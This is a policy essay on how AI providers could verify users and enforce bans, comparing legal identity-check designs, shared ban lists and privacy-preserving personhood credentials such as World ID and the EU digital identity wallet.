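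Banks have other advantages over AI providers. A bank can freeze money that is still in an account, but an AI provider can't take back an answer. Banks also work within an international system in which the Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and lists countries with weak safeguards, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim wanted a similar organisation for computing power, but model providers have no equivalent. There are also few ways to move large sums without a bank, whereas someone turned away by every AI company can still download a model.

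A duty to report suspicious chatbot conversations would also expose much more about people who turned out to be harmless than a duty to report suspicious bank transfers does. A transfer consists mainly of names, dates and amounts, while a conversation may include details of someone's illness or marriage.

### Three ways to limit the duty

A law could require model providers to check every user, only people who want high-risk capabilities, or only large customers and resellers. The table compares these designs for a hypothetical provider with 50 million users, of whom 20,000 want restricted capabilities and 5,000 are large customers or authorised resellers.

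| Who must pass a check | Number checked | Misuse the check could reach | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 million | Returns after a ban, including by one person acting alone | Stand-ins, stolen accounts and open-weight models |
| Users of high-risk capabilities | 20,000 | Requests for restricted help, such as writing exploits | Propaganda, scams and malware written in harmless-looking pieces |
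| Large customers and resellers | 5,000 | Bulk use by identifiable companies, and misuse through authorised resellers | Pools of small accounts and people who need only a few answers |

Of the three designs, only a check on all users could have helped OpenAI recognise Van Rootselaar, and only if OpenAI had verified both of her accounts. It would also make throwaway accounts much more expensive for people like ScopeCreep's developers, who used a new one for each conversation. But it would require more honest people to hand over an identity document than the other designs would, including everyone who uses a chatbot only for recipes or homework. None of the three would have stopped Storm-2139 from using stolen keys, because the keys belonged to Microsoft customers who had already identified themselves.

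In this example, 2,500 times fewer people have to show documents if the check applies only to high-risk capabilities. The check still covers the requests most likely to cause serious harm, provided that the model reliably refuses those requests from anyone who has not passed it. It would do nothing about LKM's fake news sites, because translating an article is not a high-risk capability.

The check on large customers requires the least of individuals. The provider would examine a company's ownership and business, and could require an authorised reseller to identify its own customers. The 2024 Commerce proposal similarly extended the identity duty to foreign resellers. But the unauthorised resellers behind the largest account pools would not apply for approval, so the provider would still have to find them by linking accounts.

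A law could combine these designs. Egan and Heim suggested a light check for all cloud customers and a thorough one for those above their threshold. A similar law for models could require checks for large customers and users of restricted capabilities but exempt ordinary chatbot users. In the invented example, that would mean at most 25,000 checks, or one for every 2,000 users.

### Arguments for and against a legal duty

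The best argument for a law is that companies compete for customers. If one provider asks for a passport and another doesn't, misusers will switch to the second, and so will honest customers who value their privacy. The first provider then loses business without preventing much misuse. A legal minimum for checks removes this disadvantage, at least among companies subject to the same law.

A law could also protect the people it requires companies to check. A user who shows Anthropic a passport depends largely on the company's privacy policy for protection. Legislators could limit how long companies keep documents, prohibit other uses of the data and guarantee an appeal to a human reviewer. They could also require providers to accept other evidence from people whose documents their software can't read. Without such terms, a law would mainly give companies more reason to collect documents.

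Critics can answer that misusers will move to wherever the law doesn't apply. Egan and Heim acknowledged that if the United States alone required checks on customers for computing power, those who cared most about privacy might choose foreign providers. The problem is greater for models, because switching to another chatbot takes minutes, while moving a large training job takes planning and money.

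Compliance also costs small companies more relative to their income. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect mainly companies that could afford it, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Microsoft had called for KYC. A duty on every model provider would also apply to startups with a few employees, and could reduce competition for large companies. Exempting providers below a certain size would help, but misusers could then choose an exempt provider.

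Identity checks also risk treating foreign connections as evidence of misuse. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include internet addresses in a country of concern and managers with current ties to its research institutions. These signs may justify asking more questions of a company that wants $50 million worth of computing. But if they were applied to individual chatbot users, they could exclude many honest people, much as some Russians living abroad believe happened to them at Anthropic.

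The strongest objection is that once a government has required companies to build a system for identifying every user, it can use that system for other purposes or expand it, as South Korea expanded its real-name rule. A law limited to restricted capabilities and large customers would create far fewer records, though later governments could still extend it.

### A shared list of banned users

The law could also require providers to tell one another whom they have banned. A shared list would be more reliable than occasional tips for recognising people who switch providers after a ban.

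The value of a shared ban list would depend on which identifiers it contained. A list of ScopeCreep's temporary email addresses would have been almost useless, because such addresses are easy to replace. Passport numbers are much harder to replace, but providers could share them only for users they had verified. A duty to share bans could therefore push companies to demand documents from more people.

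Egan and Heim warned that American antitrust rules could prevent cloud companies from sharing information about customers who split their work among several providers. They recommended official guidance or legal protection, and noted that US authorities had already approved of companies sharing information on cybersecurity threats. The address of a server that controls infected computers is a good example of such information, but a list of named people whom every company must refuse goes much further.

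A shared list would also make mistakes much more serious. Suppose five providers each wrongly ban 1,000 people a year, and no one is banned by more than one provider. Without a shared list, each of those 5,000 people loses one service but can still use the other four. If every provider must enforce the others' bans, they lose all five. Some would be victims of account theft, and the crime novelist from the earlier example would be unable to switch to another provider.

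These people might not know whom to ask for help. Anthropic could say it was only following OpenAI's ban, while OpenAI might refuse to explain its evidence. A successful appeal to OpenAI would restore access elsewhere only if every other provider received the correction and acted on it.

A safer law would require companies to share evidence of serious misuse, such as malware code or server addresses, and let each recipient decide what to do. If the law also covered the names of banned people, companies would need to tell those people who had listed them and why, and let them appeal to someone outside the company. Each entry would need an expiry date, and a correction by one provider would have to reach all the others. These protections would delay some justified bans, but a provider could watch a reported account closely while it checked the evidence.

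## Enforcing bans without learning names

To enforce a ban, a provider has to recognise a banned person who comes back, but it doesn't need to know who the person is. Friedman and Resnick's once-only pseudonym was an early attempt to recognise returning people without identifying them. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a broader version in which one credential would work at many services. The group included researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft.

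### What the holder proves

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. A government, a company or a charity could issue it. The issuer first checks that the applicant exists and doesn't already have one of its credentials. It can look at an identity document, scan a body part such as the iris, or rely on people it trusts to vouch for the applicant. Vouching is better evidence that the applicant exists than that they don't already have a credential, because someone with separate circles of friends might get one through each.

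The holder keeps the credential on a phone and uses it to sign up for services. A service learns only that the holder has a valid credential, and the issuer learns nothing about the sign-up. Adler and colleagues require this to remain true even if the issuer and the service pool their records.

Each credential contains a different secret, and the holder has to prove that they know it without revealing it. Identical digital passes would also hide who people are, but anyone can copy a digital pass, as the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Anonymous credentials: an illustrated primer* (2026), so one stolen pass could serve any number of bots.

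They do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a way to show someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In one design that Adler and colleagues sketch, the issuer keeps a list of numbers, one per holder, each matching a secret on that holder's phone. The holder proves that they know a secret matching one of the numbers, without revealing which one. The service sends the phone an unpredictable question that only a phone with a matching secret can reliably answer. The phone mixes fresh random numbers into each answer, so the answers never reveal the secret.

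### A pseudonym that survives a new account

This proof alone can't enforce a ban, because a banned user could give it again and look like anybody else. The service also needs a label that stays the same whenever that person signs up. The phone calculates the label as

P = F(*k*, *s*)

where *k* is the holder's secret and *s* is the service's name, for instance its web address. F is a pseudorandom function. It always gives the same output for the same inputs, but its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know *k*. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, describe this method for the European Union's digital identity wallet. The zero-knowledge proof also covers P, so the holder can't simply send a different number.

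One version turns the service's name into a number and raises it to the power *k*. In an invented example with very small numbers, Maya's secret *k* is 6, and the names of two AI providers, A and B, become 5 and 7. For A, her phone calculates 5⁶, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, which is 8. For B, it does the same with 7⁶ and gets 4, so A knows Maya as 8 and B knows her as 4.

A catches Maya writing malware and puts 8 on its ban list. She returns with a new email address, phone number and laptop, but her secret is still 6, so her phone produces 8 again and A turns her away. Her account with B still works, and B would find no match even if A sent it the ban list, because B knows her as 4. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits or more, so nobody can work out the secret from a pseudonym or tell that two pseudonyms belong to the same person. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that a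 future quantum computer could undo this protection for pseudonyms recorded today. They also describe a version that replaces the powers with a hash function, a standard way of scrambling data.

The same numbers show how Maya can prove that she knows the secret behind 8:

1. Her phone picks a random number, 3, and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10.
2. The provider replies with a random number of its own, 2.
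3. The phone answers with 3 + 2 × 6 = 15.
4. The provider checks that 5¹⁵ leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8². Both leave 19.

Someone who didn't know the 6 could prepare an answer to one question, but not to every question the provider might ask. The provider could have produced the same record alone by choosing 2 and 15 first and working back to 10, so it learns nothing about the 6 from the exchange. A complete proof also shows that the same secret is in a credential from an accepted issuer.

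For this method to work, the phone has to check which service is requesting the pseudonym. Otherwise, B could request the one meant for A and match the two accounts. The pseudonym also has to stay constant. Mayrhofer and colleagues mention that it could change every day or week for extra privacy, but each change would end any existing ban.

If OpenAI had required such a credential for every account, all of the ScopeCreep developer's accounts would have had the same pseudonym. OpenAI could also have matched Van Rootselaar's two accounts without seeing a passport or wrongly matching thousands of other people. But it would have had no verified name to give the police. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes credentials that let a third party reveal the holder's identity when required. These would make a referral easier, but users would have to trust the third party not to unmask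 them for other reasons.

Because A's ban doesn't carry over to B, the wrongly banned crime novelist could still use another provider, but so could a malware developer. At A, a mistaken ban would be much harder to escape than it is today, because a new email address wouldn't help. An appeal could still work, because the novelist can prove ownership of the banned pseudonym without giving a name.

### Three issuers and three accounts

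If three issuers each grant Maya a credential, she has three secrets and therefore three unrelated pseudonyms at provider A. The provider can ban one without recognising the other two as hers. Adler and colleagues accept this because they think a single issuer would have too much power. They argue that three credentials per person are far less of a problem than 100.

Three accounts is still a tight limit for a high-volume misuser. If each account lasts for 500 requests before a ban, Maya gets 1,500 requests in total, whereas someone with temporary email addresses can keep opening new ones indefinitely. The limit does little to stop someone who needs only a few answers.

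A service can also allow several accounts per credential, so that a person can keep work and family separate. The phone then adds a counter *i* to the calculation, P = F(*k*, *s*, *i*), and proves that *i* is no higher than the service's limit. With three issuers and three accounts per credential, Maya could open nine accounts. Because these pseudonyms are unlinkable too, a ban would close only one.

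Adler and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the overlap. A service could accept issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each require residence. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether another issuer had already accepted it.

### Nymble, BLAC and the cost of blocking strangers

Researchers studied anonymous bans long before chatbots, partly because websites struggled to block abusive users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Nymble, an early system, gave each user anonymous tickets. If a website complained about a ticket, a central manager helped the website recognise that user's later tickets. *Fair anonymity for the Tor network* (2014) notes that this worked only within a fixed period, after which the ban expired.

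Another system, BLAC, let each website keep its own ban list without a central manager. In a method of this kind that Green describes, the website sends every visitor a new random value, and the visitor's phone combines it with the secret to produce a new label. If the visitor misbehaves, the website adds the value and the label to its list. Every later visitor must prove that their secret could not have produced any label on the list. A banned person can't do this, and the website can't link anyone else's visits.

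The drawback is that with 10,000 bans on the list, every honest visitor has to prove about 10,000 extra statements at each login. The table compares the two systems to a fixed pseudonym.

| System | Who can block a user | Who can unmask a user | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pseudonym for each service | The service | Nobody, unless the secret leaks | One proof and one search of the ban list per sign-up |
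| Nymble | The service, with the central manager's help | The central manager together with a second operator that sees users' network addresses | Central servers, and a key shared with every service |
| BLAC | The service | Nobody | Proofs that grow with the ban list |

The information on Nymble's shared keys comes from *Using Range-Revocable Pseudonyms to Provide Backward Unlinkability in the Edge* (2023), which also says BLAC's proofs inherently require a lot of computation.

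A fixed pseudonym suits a chatbot provider best. BLAC adds privacy by hiding that two visits come from the same person, but a chatbot account already links its owner's conversations. The provider also needs that link to notice when forty harmless-looking requests together produce malware.

### Lost phones and coercion

If the issuer replaces the credential on a lost phone with one that contains a new secret, all of the user's pseudonyms change and their bans no longer apply. A banned user could then escape a ban by reporting a phone as lost. The replacement therefore has to contain the old secret, and the issuer must be able to check that it does without learning the secret. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that the issuer keep a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed copy that it can compare but not open.

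The holder must also back up the secret, and someone else could force them to hand it over. A violent partner or a police officer who obtained the secret could calculate the holder's pseudonym at any service. If they could also see that service's records, they could find the holder's account and see what it was used for years earlier. Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend existing encrypted phone backups and a direct transfer between old and new phones. Neither helps someone who loses an iPhone and replaces it with an Android phone, since backups generally work only within one operating system and a direct transfer needs the old phone.

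Adler and colleagues point out that short-lived credentials reduce the harm from loss or theft, because the holder can soon get another. Short lifetimes work with bans only if each renewal keeps the same secret. They also discuss issuers that store nothing linking a credential to its holder. This is better for privacy, but the issuer doesn't know which credential to cancel when somebody reports a theft.

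### What an issuer can do, and whom it leaves out

An issuer can't see where people use their credentials, but it decides who gets them. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. A dishonest issuer could also invent people and sell their credentials, and each invented person would have a clean record at every service. A provider that noticed could stop accepting the issuer's credentials, but that would also shut out the issuer's honest users.

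Governments may also want a way to unmask users. *EUDI wallet: a wallet full of loopholes*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, quotes a critic who said a draft design for the EU wallet let law enforcement trace every pseudonym to a real person. The European Commission had removed the draft rules on pseudonyms from public view and told the site that experts were still developing them.

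A credential based on identity cards excludes the same people as a passport check. Iris scans don't require papers, but people need a scanner nearby and must be willing to use it. A provider with customers around the world would probably have to accept credentials from several issuers to include most of them, and each additional issuer could give a banned user another chance to open an account.

### The trade in World ID

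World ID is the best-known attempt to give each person a single anonymous credential. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that develops it. People sign up by looking into a device called an Orb, which scans their irises. The project, originally named Worldcoin, also offered them cryptocurrency.

In 2023, reports appeared that people were selling these registrations. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* cites a Chinese outlet that found iris scans from Cambodia for sale for less than $30. The outlet did not establish whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had registered with them. Worldcoin denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

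According to a post quoted in ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market*, the buyers were in mainland China, where they couldn't register, and wanted a sign-up reward worth about $20. Anyone who paid $30 for it lost about $10 unless the cryptocurrency rose, so many buyers probably paid less or were speculating. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reports allegations that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and sell their World IDs for cash. Qian calls this trade a documented precedent for recruiting stand-ins to verify Claude accounts. The advertised prices are documented, but not the number of completed sales.

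Better evidence comes from Idena, a smaller network that tested all its users at the same time, much as Douceur's argument required. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites research which found that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts. Most of the people behind these accounts had at best been paid for access to their keys. Simultaneous tests can show that many people exist, but not that each acts independently.

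Having to pay stand-ins would still make large account pools more expensive. At $30 each, the roughly 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure would have cost $720,000, or about 4.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges, compared with 0.3 cents at $2 per account. Each ban would also permanently use up one person's pseudonym at Anthropic, so the reseller would have to keep finding new people, as it must under OpenAI's limit of one document verification per person. An anonymous credential is therefore no stronger against stand-ins than a well-enforced document check, but the provider holds much less personal data.

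The seller may not understand the consequences. Someone in a Cambodian village who sells an account for a few dollars could find years later that a major AI provider has banned them for a stranger's malware. Porcelli mentions a proposal to deter sales by letting the buyer steal the seller's secret. But this would do little to deter someone who needs the money and has no other use for the credential, and it would punish people who had been coerced.

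Thieves could also claim credentials before their rightful owners do. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security* reports that criminals can buy a scan of an identity document with a matching selfie for about the price of a takeaway meal. If an issuer accepted the scan and selfie remotely, it would later reject the real person as a duplicate.

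### What is in use at the end of 2026

World ID is the closest to a working version of the scheme, since it already gives each service its own label for a user. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* reported in April that 18 million people had scanned their irises and used their credentials 150 million times. But according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), a company can accept a selfie or a government ID instead of an iris scan, so a ban would be only as strong as the weakest check the company accepted.

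Every EU member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet must be able to create a different pseudonym for each service. *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)*, an article from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), says services can't refuse these pseudonyms unless the law requires them to know the user's identity.

These pseudonyms can't yet make a ban last. Porcelli found that the current design lets a user have several at the same service, delete them and create more. A banned user could therefore return with a new pseudonym, much as they could with a new email address. The Commission's technical papers say a limit per person will be necessary in the long run, but the current design doesn't support one. Zero-knowledge proofs are also optional in the wallet's software library and switched off in the Commission's model app.

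Other systems solve only part of the problem. Cloudflare and Apple use Privacy Pass, which gives people anonymous tokens so that they face fewer puzzles meant to keep out bots. The tokens show that someone solved a puzzle or has a genuine device. They don't show that the person is new, and a website can't use them to recognise somebody it has banned. Porcelli's proposal would issue similar tokens to holders of an EU wallet, but with today's wallets a website still couldn't keep a banned visitor out.

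No AI provider has announced that it uses personhood credentials or service-specific pseudonyms to enforce bans. Adler and colleagues recommend that services accept personhood credentials instead of ID wherever they don't need a legal name, and a provider could start by offering flagged users that choice. Far more people use ChatGPT than have scanned their irises for a World ID, so OpenAI would shut out most of its users if it required one from everyone.
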